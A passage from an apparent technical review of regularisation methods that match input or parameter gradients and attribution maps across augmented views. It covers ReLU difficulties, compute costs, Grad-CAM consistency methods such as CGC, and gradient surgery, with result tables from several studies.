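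Joo and colleagues add that a cosine penalty may not stop the gradient's length from falling towards zero at the edge of the noise range, and its direction could flip just beyond that edge. They also observed that a large weight on the cosine term can make the maps highlight edges whatever the input, so that they are very stable but contain little information about the decision.

Their final method therefore adds both terms to the loss, using the plain distance rather than its square. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. Similarity is the average cosine between the input gradients with and without noise, at the largest noise level they tried. To compute the insertion score, they start from a blank image, restore the pixels in order of their rank in the map, and average the probability of the correct class.

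| Penalty | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Similarity | Insertion | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Similarity | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 0.724 | 40.8 | 79.0% | 0.790 | 39.8 |
| Hessian size | 93.3% | 0.864 | 46.6 | 78.9% | 0.830 | 42.4 |
| Distance | 93.3% | 0.908 | 49.3 | 78.0% | 0.913 | 44.2 |
| Distance and cosine | 93.0% | 0.931 | 53.4 | 78.0% | 0.942 | 45.2 |

The distance alone produced most of the gain in similarity, despite the argument against it. The comparison somewhat favours the penalties, because Joo and colleagues chose each method's settings for the highest similarity, as long as accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point. They also differentiate a single logit, which a model can change without changing its probabilities. The insertion scores partly address this concern because they depend on the probabilities. Accuracy fell slightly, and none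 of these results show whether the models made more consistent decisions on the noisy copies.

A later experiment found that training can also reduce a different kind of penalty, one that doesn't compare views, in an unintended way. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a vision model to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs where the background always matched the class. They penalised the influence of the model's internal representation of the background on its output. When the penalty used only the gradient, the model stopped relying on the background but still represented it. Multiplying the gradient by the activation led the model to erase the background from its last layer, because shrinking the activation also reduces the penalty. These results show that training can reduce a penalty by shrinking any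 factor in it that is free to shrink.

### Why ReLU networks are awkward

A ReLU works like a gate, with a slope of 1 when open and 0 when closed. The slope stays constant as the input to the gate changes, except at the exact point where the gate flips. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + v \,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + b),$$

which is the max function when $v = 1$ and $b = 0$. Its input gradient is $(v, 1 - v)$ when the gate is open and (0, 1) when it is closed. At the views (1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.9), the gate is open on the first and closed on the second, so the squared distance between the gradients is $2v^2$, or 2.

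Raising $b$ to 0.2 would open the gate on both views. The model would then use the first feature in both cases, and the penalty would be zero. But gradient descent can't find this solution from the penalty, because the penalty's derivative with respect to $b$ is zero. As $b$ varies, the penalty stays at 2 while the gates disagree and jumps to 0 when they agree. The derivative with respect to $v$ is 4, so the penalty can only shrink $v$ until the gate has no effect.

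Etmann proves more generally that if a network uses ReLUs and the penalty uses the input gradients of its logits, the biases get no training signal from the penalty, and the weights get one only because they appear directly in those gradients. If the penalty uses the input gradient of the loss instead, the biases also get a signal, because the predicted probabilities change smoothly with them.

A smooth activation passes the missing signal through its curvature. Joo and colleagues replaced every ReLU with a Softplus,

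$$\mathrm{Softplus}(t) = \tfrac{1}{3}\log(1 + e^{3t}),$$

whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. With this change and $b = 0.05$, the squared distance in the example is only 0.044, and its derivative with respect to $b$ is about -0.019. Gradient descent then raises $b$, which is the direction that opens both gates.

The practical effect of these jumps is less clear. Varga and colleagues saw no training problems they could trace to the jumps, and suggest that a single update rarely flips many gates. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch smooths the jumps. But *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) reports a serious failure in networks trained to satisfy physical equations, where the loss also contains input derivatives. A ReLU network that started at the true solution moved away from it during training. The paper's proposed explanation is that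 automatic differentiation leaves out the spike in the derivative where a gate flips. The first two papers studied penalties on the size of a single gradient. Gradient matching depends more on the gates, since under added noise a ReLU network's logit gradients can differ only if some gate differs between the views.

### What to differentiate, and where

The log-probability of the correct class is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so its gradient, like the loss gradient, fades as the model becomes confident. The log-probability of a wrong class avoids this problem because, on a confidently classified input, its gradient is close to the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit, which does not fade.

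Fading also makes the weight $\lambda$ harder to set. Varga and colleagues, whose penalties shrink gradients rather than match them, found the loss-gradient version much more sensitive to its weight than the logit version. With 2,000 training images, the best weight for the loss-gradient version was 50 on handwritten digits but 1 on CIFAR-10. They suspect that the penalty vanishes as the model fits the training data, so the weight has to keep it from vanishing too early or too late. A logit-gradient penalty has the reverse problem, since it can grow relative to the task loss as that loss falls. Either problem could justify changing $\lambda$ during training. Starting $\lambda$ near zero also seems sensible, because an untrained network's gradients carry no information about the task.

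We can stop the gradient through one view by treating that view's input gradient as a constant target in step 7. Joo and colleagues did this for the clean image, and training ran about 25% faster with no significant difference in accuracy or in the stability of the maps. In a ReLU network, though, the choice of view can matter. If we hold the first view's gradient constant in the gate example, the penalty is still 2 but gives no training signal, because the second view's gate is closed and that view's input gradient doesn't depend on $v$.

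A penalty can also compare gradients at a hidden layer instead of at the input. This shortens the second differentiation, but the back-transformation must describe how the augmentation moves that layer's activations. If the layers above use ReLUs and the penalty compares gradients of the logits, the layers below receive no gradient from the penalty.

For a model with a single linear output, restricting the parameter-gradient penalty to the last layer reduces it to matching the activations that enter that layer. This needs no double backpropagation.

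### Cheaper routes

Finite differences can replace the second differentiation. Let $u$ be the derivative of the distance $D$ with respect to the first view's input gradient. To update the weights, training needs the derivative of $\nabla_x f(x) \cdot u$ with respect to $\theta$, with $u$ held constant, and for a small $h$

$$\nabla_\theta \big(\nabla_x f(x) \cdot u\big) \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta f(x + hu) - \nabla_\theta f(x - hu)}{2h}.$$

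Computing the right-hand side requires only ordinary backpropagation at two shifted inputs, and the same calculation works for the other view. This saves memory more than time, because the software no longer has to store the graph of the first gradient.

It can also detect gates that double backpropagation misses. In the ReLU example with $b = 0.05$ and $h = 0.03$, one of the shifted inputs opens the second view's gate. The estimated derivative with respect to $b$ is then about -16.7, which raises $b$, as in the Softplus version. But the estimate's size depends heavily on $h$, and a much smaller $h$ would give zero again.

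A cruder option is to deliberately change the input or a hidden layer and penalise the resulting change in output. In the bird experiment, Fel and colleagues tried this by replacing the background component of each image's representation with another image's. At a middle layer, this gave 93.8% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 85.9% for the gradient multiplied by the activation. So the exact gradient is not always the better training signal, at least when the designer knows which feature to suppress.

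Random projections reduce computation when a model has many outputs. A model with 100 classes has 100 logits, each with its own input gradient, and matching them separately would take about 100 times as much computation as matching one. Varga and colleagues instead take a random weighted sum of the logits and differentiate it once. This works for matching if both views use the same random weights, since the squared distance between the projected gradients then equals, on average, the total over all logits. Making the weights sum to zero also removes any function that the model adds to every logit. The average cosine between projected gradients, however, is not guaranteed to equal the cosine between the full sets. In Varga and colleagues' test on 2,000 digits, penalising the size of one random projection gave 97.79% accuracy, compared with 97.76% for penalising the size of all the gradients.

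One backward pass gives the input gradient of every example in a batch, provided the examples don't affect one another's outputs, as they do under batch normalisation. But it gives the parameter gradients only as a sum over the batch. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) explains that for language models, standard software computes this sum in a single matrix multiplication per layer and never forms each example's gradient.

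This is why Charpiat and colleagues compared batch averages. For two batches of $n_B$ inputs that the network should treat as similar, with mean output gradients $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, their penalty is

$$n_B \, \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}{\|\mu_1\| \, \|\mu_2\|}.$$

Dividing by the lengths removes the reward for shrinking both gradients. The factor $n_B$ compensates for the smaller chance differences between means of larger batches.

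Because the penalty compares mean gradients, it can be zero even when photographs and their augmented copies have different gradients. Suppose one batch holds two photographs with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other holds their augmented copies, with gradients (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both means are (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty is zero, even though each photograph's gradient is orthogonal to its copy's. Filling both batches with different views of the same photograph avoids this, because every gradient in one batch should then match every gradient in the other.

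Another approach recovers the separate gradients from quantities that the backward pass computes anyway. For one input vector, a linear layer's gradient is the outer product of the activation $a$ entering the layer and the signal $s$ coming back to it. The inner product of two such gradients is

$$(s \cdot \tilde{s})(a \cdot \tilde{a}),$$

so a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 8,192 stored numbers per view instead of 16.8 million. For text, the gradient is a sum of outer products over all tokens, and the inner product becomes a sum over all pairs of tokens from the two views. *Traceprop* (2026) rebuilds per-example gradients from the same two quantities during ordinary training, to trace predictions back to training examples. A penalty would also have to differentiate through them.

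### Time and memory

Etmann counts how many times each method has to apply a linear layer, which takes most of the computing time. For a network with $L$ layers, ordinary training on one input takes $2L - 1$ such operations. A penalty on the loss gradient raises this to $4L - 1$, because the backward pass for the task also supplies the gradient for the penalty. A penalty on any other output's gradient generally needs a separate backward pass, for a total of $5L - 2$. Applying these counts to matching in a deep network gives the following multiples of plain training on the same two views:

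| Gradient matched | Training through both gradients | One gradient held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2 | 1.5 |
| Difference between logits | 2.5 | 2 |

In a ReLU network, the 2.5 falls to 2 if the software skips the part of the calculation that is always zero. The counts exclude computing the weight gradients.

Charpiat and colleagues report that their penalty roughly doubles the time for a training step. Joo and colleagues measured larger increases for ResNet-18 over a baseline that processed only one view of each image. Training took 4.10 times as long and used 2.65 times the memory on CIFAR-10, and took 4.94 times as long and used 2.19 times the memory on ImageNet-100. If two views take twice as long as one, the penalty took about 2.1 and 2.5 times as long as a two-view baseline would. The Hessian penalty took 8.95 and 13.88 times as long as the one-view baseline on the two datasets,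 and a method that searches for the worst-case perturbation at every step took 26.45 times as long on CIFAR-10.

There seem to be no published timings for gradient matching on large language models. In related work, Fel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with penalties on how strongly one internal feature influences the output. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026) backpropagates through up to five gradient steps, but on much smaller models, and those steps change only a few memory vectors. Matching full parameter gradients would be far more demanding. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so a pair of views needs 28 gigabytes, plus memory for the graph used in the second differentiation.

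## Does matching attribution maps across image transformations improve recognition?

Matching attribution maps has raised accuracy by a few percentage points at most, mainly on small or specialised datasets. In the best-known experiment, it lowered accuracy on ImageNet. It changes the maps far more than the accuracy.

The idea is that if a model recognises a dog by its face, it should still use the face when the photograph is mirrored, rather than get the same label from the grass.

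The case for matching attribution maps is less clear-cut with crops. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* that a network can legitimately recognise a dog by its face, by its fur and tail, or by some combination. If a crop removes the face, a good model ought to switch to the fur. So requiring the same evidence makes sense only for the parts of the object that both views contain.

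### What a Grad-CAM map leaves out

Most of these methods use Grad-CAM or a close relative. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build the map from a late convolutional layer. The layer's output is a stack of small grids called channels, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at location $(i,j)$, $y^c$ the logit of class $c$, and $Z$ the number of locations. Each channel gets a weight, which is its gradient averaged over all locations:

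$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

A Grad-CAM map is much coarser than an input gradient. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the input gradient has 150,528 entries, while a Grad-CAM map has 196 in the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used and 49 at the last layer of a standard ResNet. This coarseness is useful because small shifts and pixel-level noise barely affect the map. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that pixel-level gradient pictures for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph looked almost identical, while the Grad-CAM maps separated the two animals.

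But the map sums over channels, so it shows where the evidence was without showing which features provided it. If a fur channel contributes 3 at some location in one view and a wheel channel contributes 3 at the corresponding location in the other, the two maps agree there.

Averaging the gradients can even put evidence in the wrong place. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at two locations, with gradients of 1 and 0. The weight is 0.5, so the map shows 0.5 at both locations, although a small change at the second would not affect the output. If the gradients are 1 and -1, the weight is zero and the map is blank. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identifies this averaging as the reason Grad-CAM sometimes highlights locations that the model did not use.

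Their objection doesn't apply everywhere, though. In a ResNet, the last convolutional layer feeds an average over locations and then a linear layer with weights $w^c_k$ and bias $b^c$:

$$y^c = b^c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The gradient is then $w^c_k / Z$ at every location, so averaging over locations doesn't change it. The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. For these networks, Grad-CAM at the last layer is the CAM rescaled, with its negative values set to zero.

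The formula also implies that perfectly matched CAMs guarantee equal outputs, at least for flips and other transformations that only rearrange the grid. Matched input gradients don't guarantee this. The average of the CAM is the logit minus the bias, so if flipping the image only flips the CAM, the average and the logit stay the same. Setting negative values to zero breaks the guarantee, and so does comparing maps by their cosine, which ignores their size.

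### Matching the maps directly

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification*, penalised the squared difference between the transformed CAM of the original image and the CAM of the transformed image, across all labels at once. CAMs are computed without gradients, so this early version needs no double backpropagation.

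The main test was to recognise 14 attributes, such as hats, sunglasses and long hair, in pictures of people. The model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The table gives mean average precision, which is high when the model ranks pictures with an attribute above pictures without it. Without augmentation, the model reached 83.4%.

| Transformation | Augmentation only | Augmentation and map matching |
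|---|---|---|
| Shift by 32 pixels | 83.7% | 83.9% |
| Rotation by 90° | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Scaling down | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Horizontal flip | 84.2% | 86.3% |

Matching helped least for shifts, which Guo and colleagues put down to convolution and pooling already handling them. Combining flips and scaling gave 86.8%.

With flips, matching the last layer's features gave 85.1%, matching the predicted labels 85.4%, and matching the maps 86.3%. Matching the maps gained 2.1 points over plain flip augmentation, and matching the predicted labels alone gained 1.2. A CAM penalty of zero would also make the logits equal, so only the other 0.9 points could come from the location of the evidence. The figures have no spread across runs, so those 0.9 points may be within the noise.

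The attribution maps became more consistent. On test images, the squared difference under flipping fell from 93.23 to 2.85, though this could be partly because the map values shrank, since Guo and colleagues did not normalise the maps before comparing them. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a larger network improved from 74.9% to 77.5%, but some of this gain may come from augmentation, because the baseline seems to have been trained without flipped or rescaled images.

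### Using other images as negatives

Pillai and colleagues call their method Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, or CGC. For each image in a batch, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original image, note the class with the highest score, and compute the Grad-CAM map for that class.
2. Draw a random combination of scaling, cropping and flipping, and apply it to both the image and the map.
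3. Run the model on the transformed image and compute its map for the same class, even if another class now scores highest.
4. Train the model to make this map similar to the transformed map from step 2 and different from the maps of the other images in the batch.

Holding the class fixed matters when a photograph contains both a dog and a cat. A crop might change the top class from dog to cat, and matching a dog map to a cat map would train the model to find both animals in the same place. Because the class comes from the model's own prediction, the penalty needs no labels.

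Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine between the transformed map of image $i$ and the map of transformed image $j$. With $n$ images in the batch and a temperature $\tau$, which Pillai and colleagues set to 0.5, the loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}.$$

The other images, called negatives, are included to prevent a trivial solution. A map spread evenly over the image stays even after any flip or crop, so a model could satisfy a plain matching penalty by producing such a map for every photograph. With negatives, this strategy fails because the loss stays at $\log n$ when all maps are the same.

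Pillai and colleagues tested this by training networks on ImageNet with a squared-difference penalty on normalised maps and no negative examples. They measured localisation as the percentage of the map's total value inside a human-drawn box around the object.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 69.76% | 54.47% |
| ResNet-18 | Matching without negatives | 67.00% | 44.08% |
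| ResNet-18 | CGC | 66.37% | 65.83% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.13% | 54.77% |
| ResNet-50 | Matching without negatives | 74.80% | 39.84% |
| ResNet-50 | CGC | 74.60% | 71.75% |

Plain matching did worse than ordinary training on both measures. Guo and colleagues had found that it helped, but they used a different task, a pretrained network and unnormalised maps for all labels, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

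Negatives also create a problem, because the loss pushes apart the maps of two photographs even when their objects are in the same place. This must be common in a dataset where most objects are near the centre. The model can reduce this loss by concentrating each map on a small distinctive part. In one failure that Pillai and colleagues show, the ordinary network's map for "dogsled" highlights the sled, while the CGC network's map highlights a dog.

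They also measured the CGC loss on unseen images in batches of 32, where it fell from 3.15 to 2.64 for ResNet-50. The loss would be $\log 32$, or about 3.47, if all maps were identical, and about 1.65 if maps matched perfectly within each pair and never overlapped between images. If every matching pair had one cosine similarity and every mismatched pair another, the gap between the two would have grown from about 0.16 to 0.43. We can't tell from the loss how much of this came from better agreement between views and how much from maps that differ more between images.

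With a penalty weight of 0.01, ResNet-18's localisation rose only slightly, from 54.47% to 56.18%, but its accuracy fell from 69.76% to 66.97%. Raising the weight a hundredfold lowered accuracy by only another 0.6 points. Something other than the strength of the penalty, such as a difference in training set-up, may therefore explain much of the drop.

Better-placed maps didn't improve accuracy on unfamiliar scenes either. On UnRel, a set of photographs of objects in unusual situations, such as a person riding a giraffe, localisation rose from 51.66% to 74.20%, but accuracy fell from 40.66% to 38.25%.

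### Small datasets and unlabelled images

CGC did better on fine-grained tasks, where the classes differ in small details. Pillai and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, using either the full training set or a few images per class. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary training, then with CGC.

| Dataset | 1 image per class | 5 images | 10 images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
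| Birds | 13.7% → 15.8% | 51.7% → 55.2% | 66.4% → 68.4% | 80.1% → 81.5% |
| Cars | 6.1% → 6.5% | 34.3% → 36.9% | 61.1% → 63.0% | 89.7% → 90.3% |
| Aircraft | 7.7% → 8.0% | 25.7% → 26.9% | 41.4% → 42.9% | 83.7% → 85.7% |
| Flowers | 52.1% → 53.3% | 85.6% → 85.8% | 93.2% → 93.4% | 96.1% → 96.2% |

The few-image results average 20 random draws of training images, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points, and most of the gains on birds and cars are much larger than this variation. This is the best evidence that a Grad-CAM penalty can improve recognition, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed reason. With five images per class on cars, accuracy rose by 2.6 points while localisation fell from 64.08% to 62.13%. Pillai and colleagues suspect that maps from such inaccurate models are too noisy to measure well. No run matched predictions instead of maps, so some other consistency penalty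 might have improved accuracy as much.

The CGC loss needs no labels, so one experiment trained a network with labels for 1% of ImageNet and used the remaining images only in that loss. Accuracy rose from 54.00% to 55.18%.

In a university class project, *Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency*, Lee and Cho (2021) tried a plain Grad-CAM penalty in a similar setting. They trained a ResNet-50 on 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and between 2,500 and 10,000 unlabelled ones. The loss combined the usual classification loss, a term that trained the model to predict the same label for both views of an unlabelled image, and the squared difference between the two views' maps. They repeated the experiment with maps from each of four layers.

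Across all settings, accuracy was 0.31 points above that of a network trained only on augmented labelled images, with a spread of 0.59. Their ablation removed the map term and kept the label term. It compares the best of the four layers with this reduced version:

| Unlabelled images | Best layer | Average of four layers | Without the map term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 89.89% | 89.46% | 89.19% ± 1.16 |
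| 5,000 | 90.41% | 89.86% | 89.64% ± 1.57 |
| 10,000 | 90.99% | 90.47% | 90.56% ± 1.44 |

The study gives no good reason to think that the map term helped. The best layer's advantage, at most 0.77 points, is smaller than the spread of the runs without the map term. Averaging the four layers, which avoids choosing the best one after seeing the results, gives differences of 0.27, 0.22 and -0.09 points.

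### Localisation and faithfulness

Most of these studies treat a map that lies on the object as a sign of a better model, but such a map isn't necessarily faithful, meaning that the highlighted parts drive the prediction. When Pillai and colleagues drew the maps with another attribution method, contrastive top-down attention, CGC's advantage in localisation shrank from 17 points to 0.7. Much of the improvement may therefore be specific to the Grad-CAM maps that the penalty trained, with less change in the evidence behind the predictions.

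Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues examined the question directly in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026). They trained a ResNet-50, with and without CGC, to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but neither model saw the outlines in training. Akter and colleagues split the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, so no patient appeared in both training and test data.

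| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Maps whose peak lies inside the tumour | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

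The last three rows measure faithfulness. The insertion score, which Joo and colleagues used, restores pixels in order of rank. The deletion score removes pixels in that order, so it falls if the prediction drops quickly, and the region removal score does the same with whole patches. Localisation clearly improved, but the faithfulness scores moved in different directions by less than their spread. The study therefore found no consistent gain in faithfulness, although the noise could hide a small one.

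Averaged gradients can't explain the result, because Akter and colleagues took the maps from the last stage of a ResNet, where averaging is harmless. A more likely cause is that each activation in the last layer can depend on a large part of the image, so its position on the grid only roughly indicates where the evidence came from.

A faithful map may not lie on the tumour in this dataset. Earlier work found that a model can predict the tumour type from other parts of these images, including cues from how the slices were chosen. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary model was right 94.87% of the time, but its map peaked inside the tumour in only 7.13% of cases. If the model uses such cues, moving the map onto the tumour would make the map a less accurate description of the model.

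Akter and colleagues did not measure transformation consistency, the property that CGC trains. They show a few flipped scans on which the CGC maps look more alike, but they acknowledge that this is not a measurement. They also used only one random seed, and their crops could keep as little as 8% of an image, which might remove the tumour.

### Searching for the evidence

Jiao and colleagues had already replaced gradient maps in July 2026 because they shared this distrust of them. They instead used a search that directly tests which image regions support a prediction.

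The search divides an image into 16 regions and starts from a black image. At each step it adds the region that most improves a score with three parts: the probability of the predicted class given only the chosen regions, the model's overall confidence on them, and the drop in the class's probability when they are removed from the full image. It stops when the chosen regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7. The method discards the resulting ordered list of regions if the model misclassified the image or was unsure of it, or if the regions cover too much of the image.

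The method then flips the image and the list together. At each step of the flipped list, the next region $r^*$ should beat every remaining candidate $r$ by a margin $\delta$. If $q$ is the score after adding a region to those already chosen, the ranking loss for one candidate is

$$\max\big(0, \; q(r) - q(r^*) + \delta\big).$$

With a margin of 0.1, a listed region that scores 0.50 incurs a penalty of 0.05 if a rival scores 0.45 and no penalty if the rival scores 0.30. Another term trains the model to reach the stopping probability on the flipped image using the same regions. The list stays fixed during the update, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation through the masked images. Training used 38.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 64.2 for CGC. An epoch took 5.4 hours with either method, even though the search-based method applied its penalty only once every 20 steps.

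Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet with each of three methods: their own, CGC and GC. GC is an earlier method by Pillai and Pirsiavash that trains on composite images. For GC and CGC, they replaced Grad-CAM with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based map that suits transformers. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and settings, and ImageNet-A collects photographs that earlier models tended to misclassify.

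| Fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ObjectNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.15% | 42.03 | 36.55% | 19.59% |
| GC | 82.51% | 39.78 | 38.78% | 18.13% |
| CGC | 82.50% | 38.98 | 39.12% | 19.65% |
| Search-based | 82.58% | 38.75 | 40.87% | 21.09% |

On ImageNet and ImageNet-C, the gradient-based methods achieved most of the search-based method's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. The search-based method scored 1.75 points higher than they did on ObjectNet and 1.44 points higher on ImageNet-A. Jiao and colleagues do not report the spread across runs, and they gave their own method a quarter of the initial learning rate they used for GC and CGC, which could account for differences of this size.

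The method was originally meant to improve recognition of geometrically transformed images, but its gains there were small. For a ResNet-50, average accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images rose by 0.55 points, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.12. For ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, accuracy on rotated and cropped images fell slightly, but the average rose by 0.33 points. These comparisons did not include CGC.

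The maps seem to improve far more than recognition does. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the overlap between the evidence before and after a flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while CGC left it at 0.13. The insertion score rose from 0.45 to 0.68. But Jiao and colleagues computed both measures with the same kind of search that had supervised the training, which favours their method. On all of ImageNet, they also scored how well the evidence lay on the labelled object. The search-based score rose from 0.551 to 0.683, but the score from Grad-ECLIP maps rose only from 0.740 to 0.750. CGC's localisation gain also shrank under a different attribution method, so both methods improved most on the measure closest to their training objective.

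### Agents that act on images

The problem is harder for an agent that chooses actions from camera images, because a change of background can distract it at every step. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) train such agents using saliency maps. Their map is the input gradient of the agent's value function, which estimates the future reward from an action. They keep the pixels with the largest gradients and black out the rest.

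For both the original and the augmented image, the value consistency loss penalises the difference between the estimated values of the full image and its masked version. Both full images also share one target value. The agent thus learns to estimate the value from the highlighted pixels alone in each view, but the loss doesn't compare the two views' maps, so nothing directly forces those pixels to correspond.

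Sun and colleagues tested the agents on five simulated control tasks, such as making a walker walk, with moving videos in place of the plain training background. They started from SAC, a standard learning algorithm, and added their components:

| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| SAC | 145 |
| SAC with a model that predicts the next state and reward | 403 |
| SAC with value consistency | 733 |
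| SAC with value and policy consistency | 819 |
| Full method | 853 |

The jump from 145 to 733 overstates the effect of saliency, because the value consistency module trains on augmented images and plain SAC does not. A fairer baseline is SVEA, an earlier method that trains the value function on original and augmented images without saliency masks, which reached 467. SGQN, which is also earlier and applies saliency guidance to the original images, reached 747, so value consistency alone did no better. The full method beat SGQN only with its other components, including policy consistency, which penalises differences between the agent's action probabilities on the two views and added 86 points.

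## Does making parameter updates agree across augmentations improve generalisation?

Gradient surgery, which edits conflicting gradients before each weight update, has lowered test error in most of the published comparisons below. But only one of the four surgery studies reports how much results varied across runs, and none compares surgery with ordinary training that uses a tuned loss weight for each view. The evidence for penalties is weaker, because the clearest results come from a penalty that measures the size of gradients rather than their agreement.

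A penalty changes which weights are optimal, because a lower penalty can offset a slightly higher task loss. Gradient surgery changes only the update step, not the loss. It relies on the first-order argument that a step on one view also lowers the other view's loss if their loss gradients have a positive inner product. It needs no double backpropagation because it doesn't differentiate the gradients.

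### Penalising the output's parameter gradients

Szolnoky, Andersson and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity*, extend the influence idea of Charpiat and colleagues from pairs of inputs to whole batches. They collect the inner products of the output's parameter gradients in a matrix $K$, with entries

$$K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

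To first order, a training step of size $\eta$ on the whole batch changes each output by

$$\Delta f(x_i) \approx -\eta \sum_j K_{ij} \, \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial f(x_j)}.$$

Each output therefore moves in response to the errors on all the examples, weighted by $K$. If an example has the wrong label, its own error moves its output towards that label. Correctly labelled neighbours counteract this when the off-diagonal entries of $K$ are large. If those entries are zero, the other examples have no effect on the output, so the network can memorise the wrong label.

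Szolnoky and colleagues summarise $K$ by its trace and its determinant, and treat a small value of either as a sign of high similarity. For two gradients with lengths $a$ and $b$ and cosine $c$, these are

$$\mathrm{tr}\,K = a^2 + b^2, \qquad \det K = a^2 b^2 (1 - c^2).$$

The determinant falls as the gradients line up, but the trace doesn't depend on the cosine between them. The orthogonal pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the identical pair (1, 0) and (1, 0) both have a trace of 2. Szolnoky and colleagues justify the trace as a rough measure of how much the gradients vary. This works only if the mean gradient is close to zero, since identical gradients don't vary, however long they are.

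The two penalties behaved similarly on a toy problem, and the trace takes less compute, so Szolnoky and colleagues penalised only the trace on real data. Their results therefore concern small parameter gradients, just as Drucker and Le Cun's concern small input gradients.

In the main experiment, they trained a small convolutional network on 3,000 handwritten digits with simulated motion blur and some randomly replaced labels, then tested it on sharp digits. They tuned each method once, at medium difficulty, and used those settings throughout.

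| Wrong labels | No regulariser | Dropout | Loss-gradient penalty | Trace penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| 30% | 62.0% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 93.1% |
| 60% | 37.3% | 59.2% | 80.7% | 88.4% |
| 80% | 23.9% | 39.5% | 15.1% | 74.5% |

These are accuracies at the end of training, after the other methods had overfitted. With 30% wrong labels, dropout (which switches off random connections during training) had peaked at 92.0%, only about a point below the trace penalty's final result. But with 80% wrong labels, the best peak of any other method was 62.4%, so stopping those methods early would not have matched the trace penalty's result.

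On a second task, locating 15 features in blurred photographs of faces, only dropout and the trace penalty reached an acceptable error. Without label noise, their test losses were 14.9 and 14.1, a difference within the spread across runs.

The experiments are good evidence that a trace penalty protects against wrong labels, but they don't test whether agreement between augmented views improves generalisation, because no run paired a blurred digit with its sharp original.

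### Editing the step

Gradient surgery comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks whose gradients can conflict. In *Addressing Gradient Misalignment in Data-Augmented Training for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection*, Truong, Liu and colleagues (2025) note that researchers later extended gradient alignment to domain generalisation, where a model trains on data from several sources and has to work on a new one. Those methods compare gradients between domains, which contain different examples, so they don't pair an input with its own augmentation either.

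The simplest form of surgery is PCGrad. Let $g$ and $\tilde{g}$ be the parameter gradients of the loss on the original and the augmented view. If their inner product is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot \tilde{g}}{\|\tilde{g}\|^2}\,\tilde{g}, \qquad \tilde{g}' = \tilde{g} - \frac{g \cdot \tilde{g}}{\|g\|^2}\,g.$$

Take $g = (1, 0)$ and $\tilde{g} = (-0.5, 1)$. Their inner product is -0.5, and the squared length of $\tilde{g}$ is 1.25, so

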